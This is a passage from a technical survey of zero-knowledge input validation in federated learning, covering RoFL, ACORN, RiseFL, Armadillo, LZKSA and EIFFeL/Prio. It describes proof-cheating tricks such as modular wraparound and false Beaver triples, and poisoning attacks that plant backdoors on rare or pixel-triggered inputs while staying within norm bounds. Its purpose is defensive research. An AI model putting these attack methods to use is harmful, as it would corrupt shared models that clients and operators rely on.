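ACORN uses a form of the same idea to prove that an entry x is between 0 and t − 1. The client shows that 4x(t − 1 − x) + 1 is a sum of three squares. The range doesn't have to end at a power of two. For example, if the range is 0 to 33 and x = 7, the number is 4·7·26 + 1 = 729, which equals 27² + 0² + 0².

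### How arithmetic modulo q can defeat the proof

Bünz and colleagues trace the four-square range proof to Lipmaa in 2003 and the three-square version to Groth in 2005. These early versions used commitments to whole numbers, and the commitments were large and usually needed a trusted setup. Bulletproofs uses commitments to numbers modulo q, so a client that proves an equation about squares shows only that the two sides are equal modulo q.

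Suppose q = 101 and B = 10, and a client submits an update with the single entry 49. Then

49² + 4² + 2² + 1² + 1² = 2423 = 23·101 + 100,

so the sum is 100 modulo 101 and the client passes, although its entry is nearly five times the bound. This is no lucky accident. For any entry x, the client can take the remainder of B² − x² modulo q, which is a non-negative whole number and therefore a sum of four squares. (For 49 the remainder is 22 = 16 + 4 + 1 + 1.) A larger q doesn't help by itself, because the same recipe works in every field. Without some further check, the equation doesn't restrict the update at all.

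A client can cheat this way only if some of the numbers are large. If x, a₁, …, a₄ are all smaller than √(q/10), each square is less than q/10 and their sum is less than q/2. If B² is also less than q/2, the two sides of the equation are equal as whole numbers whenever they agree modulo q. For an L2 bound on d entries, each number must be smaller than √(q/(2d + 8)), which is about 2¹¹⁵ for a million entries in Armadillo's field.

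The client must now also prove that its numbers are below a new limit, but this limit is extremely loose, so the argument isn't circular. The entries of an honest update might have 16 bits, and the client only has to show that they have fewer than about 115. RoFL doesn't take advantage of this and uses ordinary range proofs on every entry, while ACORN and Armadillo use a much shorter proof.

### The approximate smallness proof

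ACORN and Armadillo take this proof from work by Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vadim Lyubashevsky. In Armadillo's version, z is the client's vector of m numbers, including the extra numbers for the squares, and T is the loose limit.

1. The client commits to z and to a mask, which consists of 128 random numbers.
2. The verifier sends a random table with 128 rows and m columns. Each cell is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each.
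3. For each row, the client multiplies every entry of z by its cell, adds up the results and adds one number from the mask. It sends the 128 totals.
4. The verifier rejects if any total is below −T/2 or above T/2.
5. With a single inner product of length m + 128, the client proves that it computed the totals from the numbers to which it had committed.

Suppose that some entry of z is larger than T. In each row, the cell for that entry is 0 half of the time and 1 or −1 the other half. Changing the cell from 0 to 1 or −1 moves the row's total by more than T, but two acceptable totals differ by at most T. So, whatever the rest of the row contains, a zero cell and a non-zero cell cannot both give an acceptable total, and the client passes the row with probability at most 1/2. For example, if T is 20, totals from −10 to 10 pass. If the entry is 49 and the mask is 5, the total is 5, 54 or −44,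 and only 5 passes. The client passes all 128 rows with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

An honest client must pass almost every time, so T must be much larger than the true bound B. A row adds at most m numbers of size at most B with random signs, so its sum is typically around √m·B or less. Ma and colleagues allow for sums of up to 13.78√m·B. To hide the sum, the mask has to be about 128 times as wide as that, so T must be at least 27.56·128·√m times B. An L-infinity proof on a million entries involves 4 million numbers, which makes this factor about 7 million.

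A cheating client is therefore certain to fail only if some entry exceeds 7 million times the bound. If its largest entry is between the bound and that limit, it may pass. The approximate proof cannot replace the equation with squares, which enforces the exact bound, but it rules out wraparound by a wide margin. With 16-bit entries, T is about 2⁴⁰, while Armadillo's three-square identity is safe up to about 2¹²⁴. Bell and colleagues use a slightly smaller factor, 2,500√m, and calculate that even 64-bit entries would allow vectors with 2⁹⁰ entries.

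A total near the edge of the mask's range would leak information about the row's sum, since an extreme positive total suggests that the sum was positive. If any total goes past T/2, the client discards the whole set and starts again with a new mask. The totals it sends are uniformly random and carry no information about z. An attempt succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, so the client needs 2.7 attempts on average.

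### Why an L-infinity bound costs more than an L2 bound

For an L2 bound, the client adds four numbers to the whole update. For an L-infinity bound it adds three numbers to every entry. With B = 10, the update (3, −4, 5) needs the three equations

A client can prove that each coordinate x of its update is between −10 and 10 without revealing x. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows integers a, b and c such that 4x² + a² + b² + c² = 401 over the integers. Since squares can't be negative, 4x² is at most 401, so the integer x is at most 10 in absolute value. Suitable a, b and c exist for every x in this range. For the update (3, 4, 5), the client can use 4·3² + 18² + 5² + 4² = 401, 4·4² + 16² + 9² + 0² = 401, and 4·5² + 16² + 6² + 3² = 401.

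The verifier's random r combines these equations into one, with 401(1 + r + r²) on the right. Extra equations therefore add almost nothing to the proof's length, but the client still has to commit to 12 numbers and do arithmetic on all of them, compared with 7 for the L2 proof. For a million entries, this proof needs 4 million numbers and the L2 proof needs 1,000,004.

The proofs in Armadillo have the following lengths, leaving out small constants. A longer proof takes proportionally more work.

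| Step | L2 bound | L-infinity bound |
|---|---|---|
| Equation with squares | d | 4d |
| Proof that the two copies of the vector match | 2d | 8d |
| Approximate smallness proof | d | 4d |

Every step is four times as long for the L-infinity bound. Ma and colleagues reduce the difference by merging the last two L-infinity steps into a single proof of length 8d. The total length is then 12d, compared with 4d for the other bound.

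An Armadillo client has to prove two L-infinity bounds, one on its update and one on the random error in its encryption. Without the second bound, a malicious client could hide a huge error in its message and corrupt the decrypted sum. The permitted error is too large for the exact proof, so the client splits each error into a high part and a low part, like the tens and units of a decimal number. It proves an exact bound on the high part and an approximate bound on the low part, where a loose limit does little harm. The client's proofs have a total length of about 30d, including 24d for the two L-infinity proofs and 4d for the L2 proof.

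ACORN reduces the work by checking that the two copies of the vector match inside the main equation. If the copies of an entry are z and z′ and s is a random number chosen after the client has committed to both, then (z + s)(z′ − s) = zz′ + s(z′ − z) − s². The middle term vanishes when the copies match, and otherwise it almost certainly makes the equation fail. ACORN also includes the approximate smallness proof in the same inner product, so one constraint of length about 4d covers all the checks.

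In RoFL, an L2 bound takes more work to prove than an L-infinity bound, because the client proves it on top of a range proof for each entry. To show that its update has L2 norm at most B, the client first proves that each entry lies between −B and B. These range proofs rule out wraparound, and they exclude no honest client, since an update with L2 norm at most B cannot have an entry larger than B in absolute value. The client then commits to the square of each entry, proves that each square is correct, and proves that the squares sum to at most B².

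Lycklama and colleagues also offer an L-infinity check that takes less work. After the client has committed to all its entries, the server picks a random sample, and the client proves the bound only for those. If 1 per cent of the entries are too large and the server samples 1,000, the chance that it misses all of them is about 1 in 23,000. But an attacker who enlarges a single entry in an update of a million would nearly always go undetected. Lycklama and colleagues accept this but think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, criticising a similar shortcut in a system called zPROBE, object that changing one or a few entries by a large amount is enough to corrupt a model. Their objection is strongest for sabotage, since one enormous weight can ruin a model's output, while a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact is harder to plant this way. Sampling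 does not work for the L2 bound, because one unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around, as the 49 did.

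## Norm-bound systems: their costs and how far a bound limits poisoning

Most published systems for checking hidden updates enforce a norm bound and little else. They use the same few proof techniques, but on one test machine a client with 100,000 parameters needed 9 seconds in one system and more than 8 minutes in another. They also differ in what the server can do after it catches a cheating client, and in how many times it must wait for clients to respond.

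### RoFL and the size of its messages

In ordinary masking, a client with entry w and mask r sends w + r. In RoFL it sends two group elements, w·G + r·H and r·G. The first is a Pedersen commitment, so the client can run its range proof directly on the message that enters the sum. The server adds the commitments from all clients and gets W·G + R·H, where W is the sum of the entries and R the sum of the masks. The unmasking step of secure aggregation gives the server R, so it can subtract R·H to get W·G. It can recover W from this only because W is small, about 32 bits. Recovery takes 0.39 seconds for 262,000 entries.

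The second element lets the server detect false masks. The server adds up the elements r·G and compares the total with R·G. If they differ, some client used the wrong mask, but the server can't tell which one, so it abandons the round and starts again with other clients. A failed range proof does identify its sender, and in Lycklama and colleagues' protocol the server discards that client's input and flags the client as corrupt. An attacker who wants to block training would therefore submit a valid update and cheat on the masks. Ma and colleagues simply class RoFL with the systems that must abort once they detect a malicious client, and they count six rounds of messages in its protocol.

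For 262,000 parameters, a RoFL client sends 51 MB to prove an L-infinity bound and 75 MB to prove an L2 bound, 48 and 72 times the size of the plain update. The range proof is tiny. Nearly all the rest is the two group elements for each entry and a proof that both contain the same random value r, about 192 bytes per entry in all. Making the proofs takes a client 154 seconds for L-infinity and 157 for L2 on a machine with 16 virtual processors, and roughly three times as long on a machine with two. The server takes 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proofs, so checking 48 clients takes one such machine about 15 minutes. The server can split this work among several machines, or start the next round and check the old proofs while the clients train.

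Lycklama and colleagues measured the overhead in full training runs. With 48 clients and an image model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone. They estimate that a round with a complete L-infinity check would take 2,216 seconds. Checking a random sample of the entries reduced this to 131 seconds. Sampling is unsafe for the L2 bound, so they had the clients train only 40,000 random combinations of the weights. A round then took 208 seconds, and accuracy fell from 86 to 82 per cent. The relative overhead was much smaller for a text model with 818,000 parameters, because training itself took most of the time. With sampling, a round went from 881 seconds to 1,114.

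General-purpose proofs would have shortened the messages. Lycklama and colleagues tested Groth16, a widely used proof system that needs a trusted setup, on 8,192 entries of 8 bits. Its proofs were 192 bytes long and the server checked one in 0.01 seconds, but a client needed 610 seconds to make one, compared with 5.5 seconds for RoFL's own method.

### ACORN, with and without removal

Bell and colleagues avoid RoFL's long messages in ACORN by committing to the whole update at once and packing several entries into each number that a client sends. Their table assumes that up to 5 per cent of clients are malicious and up to 5 per cent drop out. With 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, a client would send 705 KB in the clear, 1,030 KB with secure aggregation, and 1,032 KB with ACORN-detect, the simpler of ACORN's two versions. The proof therefore adds only about 2 KB to secure aggregation, and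 Bell and colleagues consider bandwidth the deciding factor in many real deployments. The client's computation is still slow, with ACORN-detect taking just under 80 seconds on a standard laptop to show that each of 250,000 entries lies within a bound of 2¹⁶.

The two versions differ in how they handle masks that do not cancel. In ACORN-detect, the clients jointly prove that their masks add up correctly, without talking to one another. If the proof fails, the server knows that somebody cheated and must abandon the round. In ACORN-robust, each client shares masks with a few neighbours, and both clients in a pair must commit to the same mask. If their commitments differ and one of the two is honest, the server can identify the cheater. Two malicious neighbours could agree on a false mask, so clients must commit before they learn who their neighbours are, and the server removes cheaters over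 several rounds.

Removal therefore adds rounds to the protocol, and it also takes more bandwidth. Ma and colleagues count seven rounds for a corrected version of ACORN-detect, and 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust with 500 to 2,000 clients, depending on how many are malicious. With 262,144 entries, an ACORN-robust client sends 1,350 KB, or 14 MB if the protocol must withstand a third of the clients cheating and a third dropping out. ACORN-detect needs only 1,064 KB in that case.

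### RiseFL's approximate check

RiseFL, the system in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, checks an L2 bound B without proving anything about the size of individual entries. The server and the clients generate k random vectors a₁, …, a_k, whose entries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The client computes the inner product of its update u with each vector and proves that

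⟨a₁, u⟩² + … + ⟨a_k, u⟩² ≤ γ·B²

for a public number γ. This works because each squared inner product equals the squared length of u on average. For example, u = (3, 4) has length 5. The random vector (0.5, −1.2) gives 1.5 − 4.8 = −3.3, whose square is 10.89. Other vectors give more or less than this, and the average over many of them approaches 25. How widely the sum spreads around its average depends only on k and the length of u, so the direction of the update makes no difference.

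The server announces the seed for the random vectors only after the clients have committed to their updates. A client that knew the vector (0.5, −1.2) beforehand could submit (12,000, 5,000), whose inner product with it is zero. Whenever d is larger than k, there are huge updates whose inner products with all k vectors are zero. The seed also depends on the clients' public keys, which prevents the server from choosing a vector such as (1, 0, …, 0) to learn about a single entry.

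With k = 1,000, the client makes range proofs for about 1,000 numbers even if its update has a million entries. It still commits to every entry separately, which takes 48 of its 79 seconds for a million entries.

RiseFL gives up a sharp limit on update length. It allows an honest client whose update has length exactly B only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of failing. With k = 1,000, the sum for such an update averages 1,000·B², so γ has to be about 1,700 to keep the chance of failure that low. An update of length 1.2B averages 1,440·B² and very probably passes, whereas one of length 1.4B averages 1,960·B² and almost certainly fails. According to the RiseFL paper, an attacker who best balances a long update against the chance of passing has an expected effect on the sum of client updates 1.24 times what an exact bound would allow. This falls to 1.13 times with k = 3,000 and 1.08 times with k = 9,000.

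The server can remove bad updates as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The protocol has three stages, in which the clients commit, prove and aggregate. Each client uses one random number to hide the entries of its update in commitments, and shares that number among all the clients with Shamir's scheme. After the server publishes the list of rejected clients, the others add up only the shares that belong to accepted updates, which lets the server decode the sum of those updates.

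The RiseFL paper compares RiseFL with RoFL and ACORN on a single thread of a laptop processor, with 100 clients, 16-bit entries and k = 1,000. The ACORN version tested doesn't remove bad updates.

| System | Client time, d = 1,000 | Client time, d = 100,000 | Server time for all clients, d = 1,000 | Server time for all clients, d = 100,000 | Data per client, d = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
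| RoFL | 4.5 s | 502 s | 91 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 2.6 s | 261 s | 59 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 1.6 s | 9.3 s | 77 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

RiseFL has little advantage for small models, and its server has none over ACORN's, because at 1,000 parameters RiseFL uses at least as many random vectors as the model has parameters. At 100,000 parameters, its clients compute 28 times faster than ACORN's but send over ten times as much data. At a million parameters, RiseFL was the only one of the three systems to finish, because the others ran out of memory on the 16 GB machine.

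The absolute times depend heavily on the machine and the code. Bell and colleagues report that ACORN takes under 80 seconds for 250,000 entries, about eight times faster per entry than the time in the table. RiseFL's designers also left out ACORN's batch verification, in which the server checks many proofs in one calculation. They argue that it would have helped little with 10 malicious clients among the 100, because one false proof makes the whole batch fail. With few malicious clients, the gap in server time would be much narrower.

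### Armadillo and the cost of waiting

Armadillo removes bad updates in three rounds, whatever the number of clients. In the first round, each client sends its encrypted update with its proofs, along with shares of its encryption key for a committee of 512 clients. In the second, the server checks the proofs and the committee members check their shares. In the third, the members add up the shares of the accepted clients, and the server uses these sums to decrypt the total of their updates.

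A malicious client could send a correct share to one member and a false one to another. All members must add up shares from the same set of clients, or the result will decode to nonsense, so a member that receives a false share complains to the server. The member also proves what the share decrypts to, so that it cannot invent a complaint. The server compares the decrypted share with the client's commitment and, if they don't match, tells all members to leave that client out. Members may also send false sums in the last round, and the server corrects these with the redundancy in Shamir's scheme.

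Armadillo's proofs take about 1 second for 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for 16,000, on one thread of a recent Apple processor. Ma and colleagues estimate that this is about 1.6 times the client computation of ACORN-robust. Bell and colleagues never implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues counted its operations and timed each kind. Most of Armadillo's extra work is proving that the random error in the encryption is small, which takes 6.2 of the 15 seconds.

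Armadillo's fewer rounds more than make up for this in the simulations. The server waits a fixed time for answers in each round and treats late clients as lost. If a protocol tolerates a total loss of 10 per cent, it can lose 3.3 per cent in each round with three rounds, but only 1.1 per cent with nine. With more rounds, the server must therefore wait more often, and longer each time so that fewer clients are late. With 1,000 simulated clients, the server needed to wait 12 seconds a round with Armadillo and 22.5 to 25.5 seconds with ACORN-robust. A complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust.

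This advantage depends on the size of the model. Armadillo uses 32 bytes per entry, and a client sends 660 KB for 16,000 entries. At 262,144 entries, the encrypted update alone would take more than 8 MB, compared with 1,350 KB for ACORN-robust. If proof times keep growing in proportion to d, an Armadillo client would compute for about four minutes at that size and an ACORN-robust client for about two and a half. The difference would offset much, but not all, of the time Armadillo saves by waiting less. Ma and colleagues tested nothing beyond 16,000 entries and describe the system as one for small models on phones and similar devices.

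The server's time is also a best case, because Ma and colleagues measured it with valid proofs only. With batch verification, each additional client adds about 15 milliseconds at 16,000 entries. If one client sends an invalid proof, the batch fails and their program checks all the proofs one by one. A few cheating clients in every round could therefore slow the server considerably unless it bans them.

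### LZKSA and what its speed-up compares

Elliptic-curve group operations account for much of the computation in all four of these systems, because each one takes far longer than adding or multiplying ordinary numbers. *LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) uses polynomial arithmetic instead. Its security rests on Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors), the problem of finding a secret polynomial given its products with known polynomials plus small random errors. Its seven proof protocols let a client show that it used the right keys, that its update satisfies an L-infinity or L2 bound, and that the update points in roughly the same direction as a given vector. If a client's proof fails, the server can exclude that client from the current aggregation and later ones.

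For the L-infinity bound on an image-classification task, Lu and Lu report that LZKSA takes 0.02 seconds to make a proof and 0.0062 seconds to check it. They measured 94 and 29.9 seconds for RoFL, and 78.7 and 33.9 seconds for ACORN. By these figures, LZKSA is about 4,000 to 5,500 times faster, which is more than the thousandfold improvement Lu and Lu give as their general result.

The speed comparison is fair only if each system holds a cheating client to the same limit. Lattice proofs of smallness often save time by proving a weaker statement. An honest client's numbers satisfy the bound B, but the proof guarantees only that a client's numbers are below B times a factor called the slack. The approximate smallness proof in ACORN and Armadillo has a slack in the millions, and both systems add an equation with squares to enforce the exact bound. An operator would need to know LZKSA's slack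 for the chosen d before comparing its speed with theirs, since a proof with a nominal bound of 1 and a slack of 10 enforces a bound of 10.

Lu and Lu call their system, LZKSA, quantum-safe. The other systems are not, because their security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to calculate, and a large quantum computer could calculate them. It could forge the proofs, and in RoFL it could also take an old recorded message, work out r from r·G, and read the update. Calculating discrete logarithms does not break Ring-LWE, but how hard a Ring-LWE problem is depends on its parameters. Secure aggregation usually needs larger numbers than ordinary lattice encryption so that the sum of many updates fits, and larger numbers tend to make lattice problems easier. Supporting the quantum-safe claim therefore requires a security estimate for LZKSA's own parameters.

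### Privacy against a malicious server

RoFL and ACORN-detect both claim privacy against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues object that binding commitments block the usual privacy proof.

Suppose the simulator sends the number 50 for some client, modulo 100. A malicious server can wait for the messages before declaring which clients have dropped out, so the simulator has to send 50 before it is settled which updates the sum will include. Once the simulator receives the sum, the client's update may have to appear to be 7, which requires a mask of 43. The client derives its mask by hashing a secret seed, and the proof treats the hash function as a source of random numbers that the simulator controls, so the simulator can then set the seed's hash to 43.

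With input validation, the client must send a commitment to its mask along with the 50, and prove that the mask is the hash of its seed. The simulator has already committed to some other number, such as 12, and cannot change it to 43. This gap in the proof technique is not an attack on either system, but it leaves an operator who distrusts the server with only the claim to rely on. ACORN-robust claims privacy only against a semi-honest server. RiseFL claims privacy against a malicious server, and its definition gives the simulator the honest clients' sum from the start, which avoids the problem of a set that the server fixes late.

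Armadillo also needs a semi-honest server because a malicious one could exploit its complaints. The server could forward an honest client's encrypted share to a committee member with a false commitment, and the member's complaint would reveal the share. Aggregation alone also does not protect clients from a server that manipulates the training. Bell and colleagues exclude from their analysis an attack in which the server sends a specially crafted model to certain clients to extract their data from the sum. They suggest that clients compare hashes of the models they received before continuing.

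### Poisoning that a norm bound stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds on two tasks. In the first, 3,383 clients, each with one person's handwritten digits, trained a small network, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In the second, 100 clients shared a set of everyday photographs, with 40 clients per round, and the attacker wanted the model to classify green cars as birds. Honest clients hold many similar examples, so their updates keep moving the model back towards the right answer.

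An L2 bound of 4.0 on the first task and 5.0 on the second stopped the single-round attack, in which one client scales up its update to replace the model. The attack also failed when the attacker knew the bound and adapted to it. Lycklama and colleagues tested attackers that kept the update within the bound throughout training, changed only weights that honest clients rarely touch, or simulated several future rounds to plan ahead.

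A persistent attacker controlled one client in every round. Without a bound, it kept the backdoor's accuracy above 95 per cent on the first task and 80 per cent on the second. On the first task, a bound of 1.0 defeated the attack, 10 was too loose and 0.1 was too tight. On the second, 5.0 defeated it, 30 was too loose and 1.0 was too tight. The bounds that worked hardly reduced accuracy on normal inputs, while the tight ones slowed training because honest clients had to shrink their updates a great deal. The loose bounds were 6 to 10 times the ones that worked, so the factor of 1.24 that an attacker can gain from RiseFL's approximate check is unlikely to help much. A slack of 10 could let an attacker send updates as large as the loose bounds allowed.

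A fixed bound becomes looser over time, since honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have clients report the length of their updates and set the bound at 1.5 times the median. Clients needn't prove that they reported the true length, because a minority of false reports can shift the median only by a limited amount. The server learns the length of each update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

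Untargeted attacks, which aim only to spoil the model, were easier to stop than backdoors. Under reasonably tight bounds, 500 rounds of a strong untargeted attack lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. The attack became effective when the bound was about 30 times the median, whereas backdoors already succeeded at 15 times. Bell and colleagues cite a study by Shejwalkar and colleagues that also found that norm bounds were enough to protect large real-world deployments from untargeted poisoning. In tests with 10 malicious clients out of 100, RiseFL's designers found that its approximate check kept models about as accurate as an exact check did. The malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates, enlarged them, added noise or trained on false labels.

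RoFL lets the server check only a random sample of an update's entries, on the assumption that a harmful update must exceed the L-infinity bound in at least 0.5 per cent of its entries. Lycklama and colleagues tested this assumption on the car task with an attacker who enlarged only the largest entries and clipped the rest. The backdoor always worked when the attacker enlarged 10 per cent of the entries, worked less than half of the time at 5 per cent, and never worked at 2 per cent or below. This supports the assumption for scaled backdoors, but it does not answer Bell and colleagues' objection that an attacker who aims to wreck the model can do so with a single enormous entry.

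The bound loses its effect as more of the clients in each round are malicious, because it limits only what each client contributes, and enough clients can still shift the average together. On the digit task, the backdoor's accuracy stayed near zero when up to 6.6 per cent of the clients in a round were malicious, and exceeded 50 per cent when 26.7 per cent were. On the photographs, it was low up to 5 per cent and exceeded 50 per cent when half were malicious. At that point the attackers gain little from crafting updates, since training on false labels works nearly as well.

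### Backdoors that fit within the bound

Lycklama and colleagues then changed the attacker's target to inputs that honest clients rarely have, which they call tail targets because they lie in the long tail of the data. On the digit task, these were sevens with a horizontal bar, in the European style. On the other task, they were photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker wanted the model to label as trucks.

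Under a norm bound, an attacker could not plant a backdoor on rare inputs in a single round, but an attacker with one client in every round succeeded slowly. The backdoor reached 50 per cent accuracy after 75 rounds on the digit task and after 500 on the photograph task, while backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10 per cent throughout. Small updates were enough because few honest clients have examples that would correct the model. In a test without a bound, a backdoor planted on rare inputs in a single round lasted at least 200 rounds on the digit task, while one on common inputs almost vanished after a few.

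An attacker can make a common target rare by adding a small pattern of pixels to it. When Lycklama and colleagues did this to the ordinary sevens and green cars, the backdoor's accuracy under the bound rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on the cars. The model learned even random noise almost perfectly within 100 rounds. The researchers conclude that a norm bound cannot stop such attacks without also preventing the model from learning rare but genuine examples, since both rely on the same ability to memorise.

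They still consider the bound worthwhile because they think few attackers can take part in round after round. If the server picks 100 phones at random for each round, an attacker needs to control about 1 per cent of all phones to have one in a typical round, which is a great many devices in a large deployment. The argument is much weaker for a group of hospitals or banks. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, a single malicious one can attack every time and makes up 10 per cent of the clients, more than the share at which the bound reliably held in the experiments.

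*WhiteCloak*, by Lu, Cui and Lu, overstates what Lycklama and colleagues found in RoFL. It extends ACORN to clients who stay anonymous and take a new pseudonym in each round. To keep clients the server has caught cheating from returning under another name, WhiteCloak makes each client prove in zero knowledge that it is not on a blacklist, which adds 1.42 seconds to a round with 500 clients and 19,000 parameters. In explaining why ACORN's checks are enough to protect the model, the paper cites RoFL as evidence that input validation "neutralizes both single- and multi-round attacks". This is right for single-round attacks, and for persistent attacks on common inputs if few clients are malicious, but RoFL's experiments with rare inputs contradict it. Blacklisting does not help either, because a client that plants a backdoor on rare inputs can keep every update within the bound and never fail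 a check.

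## Proving arbitrary checks: secret-shared proofs and EIFFeL

Range proofs can show that an update is short, but an operator may also want to test its direction or its distance from a trusted example. EIFFeL, by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, supports any test that the server can write as a public arithmetic circuit. Its proofs come from *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), an earlier system for collecting statistics from phones, cars and web browsers. A Prio client splits its data among a few servers by additive secret sharing and adds a proof, also in shares, that lets the servers confirm that the hidden data are valid. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call this proof a secret-shared non-interactive proof, or SNIP.

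### Turning a computation into polynomials

Suppose two servers hold shares of the update (3, 4) and must check that its squared length is exactly 25. A real norm bound is an inequality and needs a larger circuit. The circuit for this check has two multiplication gates, 3·3 = 9 and 4·4 = 16. It adds the results and subtracts 25, and the update passes if the output is 0. The servers can add and subtract shares by themselves, so they need the client's help only with the two multiplications.

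The client numbers the gates 1 and 2. It takes the line f that passes through the gates' left inputs, so f(1) = 3, f(2) = 4 and f(t) = t + 2. The line g through the right inputs is the same, because each gate squares a number. The client then multiplies them:

h(t) = f(t)·g(t) = t² + 4t + 4.

The values h(1) = 9 and h(2) = 16 are the outputs of the two gates. The client sends each server a share of each of the three coefficients of h.

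The servers can compute their shares of f and g from the shares they already hold. Suppose server 1 holds the shares 8 and −2 of the update, and server 2 holds −5 and 6. The line f passes through s at 1 and s′ at 2, so f(t) = s(2 − t) + s′(t − 1), and each server only has to multiply its shares by public numbers and add the results. At t = 5, server 1 gets 8·(−3) + (−2)·4 = −32 and server 2 gets (−5)·(−3) + 6·4 = 39. These add up to 7, which is f(5). In a deeper circuit, where one gate's output feeds another gate, the servers take their shares of that output from h.

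The servers now hold shares of f, g and h without having exchanged a message. To check that h(1) + h(2) − 25 is 0, they publish their shares of this number. They also have to check that h is the product of f and g.

### How a false polynomial fails

Suppose a cheating client has the update (3, 5), whose squared length is 34, and sends the old polynomial h(t) = t² + 4t + 4. The output looks right because h(1) + h(2) − 25 = 9 + 16 − 25 = 0. But the servers derive f from their shares of 3 and 5 and get f(t) = 2t + 1, so f·g is 4t² + 4t + 1. This differs from h by 3t² − 3, which is zero only at t = 1 and t = −1.

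After the client has sent everything, the servers pick a random number r and test whether f(r)·g(r) = h(r). At r = 5, the left side is 121 and the right side is 49. The client escapes detection only if r is 1 or −1, which happens with probability 2/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

If a client gives a false gate output, f·g differs from h at the earliest gate where it does so. The inputs to that gate depend only on the client's data and on earlier, correct outputs, so the servers' f and g have the right values there. Their product is the true output, which h doesn't match. With M multiplication gates, f and g have degree M − 1, so f·g − h has at most 2M − 2 roots, and the chance that the false output goes undetected is at most (2M − 2)/|F|.

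### Multiplying two secrets with a Beaver triple

The test requires the servers to multiply f(r) by g(r), which are both split into shares between them. They use a method that Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s. It needs a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into shares. Nobody who holds only some of the shares knows a, b or c.

Suppose the secrets are x = 3 and y = 4 and the triple is (2, 5, 10). The servers publish their shares of d = x − a = 1 and e = y − b = −1. These differences reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and the servers use each triple only once. Since x·y = (a + d)(b + e),

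x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 10 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 12.

Since d and e are now public, the servers multiply shares only by public numbers. One server also adds d·e, and the result is a pair of shares of 12.

| | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| y | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| a | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| c = a·b | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| d = x − a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e = y − b | −1 | −3 | 2 |
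| x·y | 12 | −4 | 16 |

In ordinary multi-party computation, the parties run a resource-intensive protocol to make their triples. But in Prio, the client makes the single triple that its proof needs, which gives it another chance to cheat. For example, the client with the update (3, 5) could claim that its gates output 4.5 and 20.5, using ordinary fractions in place of field elements. Both claims are 4.5 too low, and they add up to 25. The difference f·g − h is then 4.5 at every point, and a triple whose c is also 4.5 too low would cancel it for any r the servers pick.

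To prevent this, the servers test whether r·(f(r)·g(r) − h(r)) is zero. The client's lie now contributes 4.5r. The client makes the triple before it knows r, and a fixed error in the triple can cancel 4.5r for only one value of r.

A dishonest server could also use this step to learn about an honest client's data. If it adds 1 to its published share of d, the client's test gives r·g(r) instead of zero, and the server learns g(r). In the example, g(5) = 4·4 − 3·3 = 7, a combination of the client's secret numbers. The client therefore also picks random values for f(0) and g(0) and sends shares of them, which makes g(r) random unless r is the number of a gate. Together with the extra factor r, this raises the degree of the polynomial under test to 2M + 1 and a cheating client's chance of passing to (2M + 1)/|F|. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give this bound in their appendix and (2M − 2)/|F|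 in their main text, but the difference does not matter for the circuits in their experiments.

Prio keeps a client's data private as long as at least one server is honest. Soundness requires all the servers to be honest, and a single dishonest server can make the others reject a valid client.

### The number of multiplications sets the price

A SNIP uses no elliptic-curve operations, and the servers do about as much arithmetic as they would to evaluate the circuit on unprotected data. They exchange a few hundred bytes per client, regardless of circuit size. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran five servers around the world and found that Prio slowed data collection by a factor of 5.7 compared with a system with no privacy. Conventional zero-knowledge proofs slowed the servers by a factor of 267. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, a Prio client needed 26 milliseconds of computation.

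The drawback is the length of the proof. The polynomial h has 2M + 1 coefficients, so a circuit with 4d multiplications produces a proof about eight times as long as the update. Groth16, the general-purpose system that Lycklama and colleagues tested, keeps proofs short for any circuit, but clients take far longer to make them. With a SNIP, an operator can estimate a predicate's overhead by counting its multiplications between secret values.

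By that count a norm bound seems to need little work, with d squares and one comparison. But a sum of squares can wrap around the field, and to prevent this the client usually shares every binary digit of every entry as a separate field element. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) puts the extra communication at more than 1,500 per cent for two-server systems like Prio. In the paper's own protocol, the client doesn't share the digits. The servers first check that the sum of squares lies between 0 and B² modulo q, where B is the norm bound and q is the size of the field. The true sum is then either at most B² or at least q. To tell which, they take inner products of the update with random vectors of −1, 0 and 1. These are small for a short update and probably large for one whose sum has wrapped around. The few inner products need range checks, but the individual entries don't. Rothblum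 and colleagues calculate a communication overhead of 22 per cent for 10,000 entries and 0.49 per cent for a million.

### EIFFeL's four rounds

EIFFeL has a single server, so the clients verify one another's proofs. Some of these clients may be malicious, and with Prio's additive shares, one false share would corrupt the result. EIFFeL therefore uses Shamir's scheme with a threshold of m + 1, where m is the largest number of malicious clients it tolerates. Even if all m work together with the server, they learn nothing from their shares. Any m + 1 honest clients can do the verification that Prio's servers do.

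1. Each client posts a public encryption key on a bulletin board, a log that everyone can read and nobody can alter. The server posts the predicate.
2. Each client makes a SNIP for its own update and splits the update and the proof into shares. It encrypts every share for its recipient and posts them all, with check strings that let each recipient confirm that its share belongs with the others.
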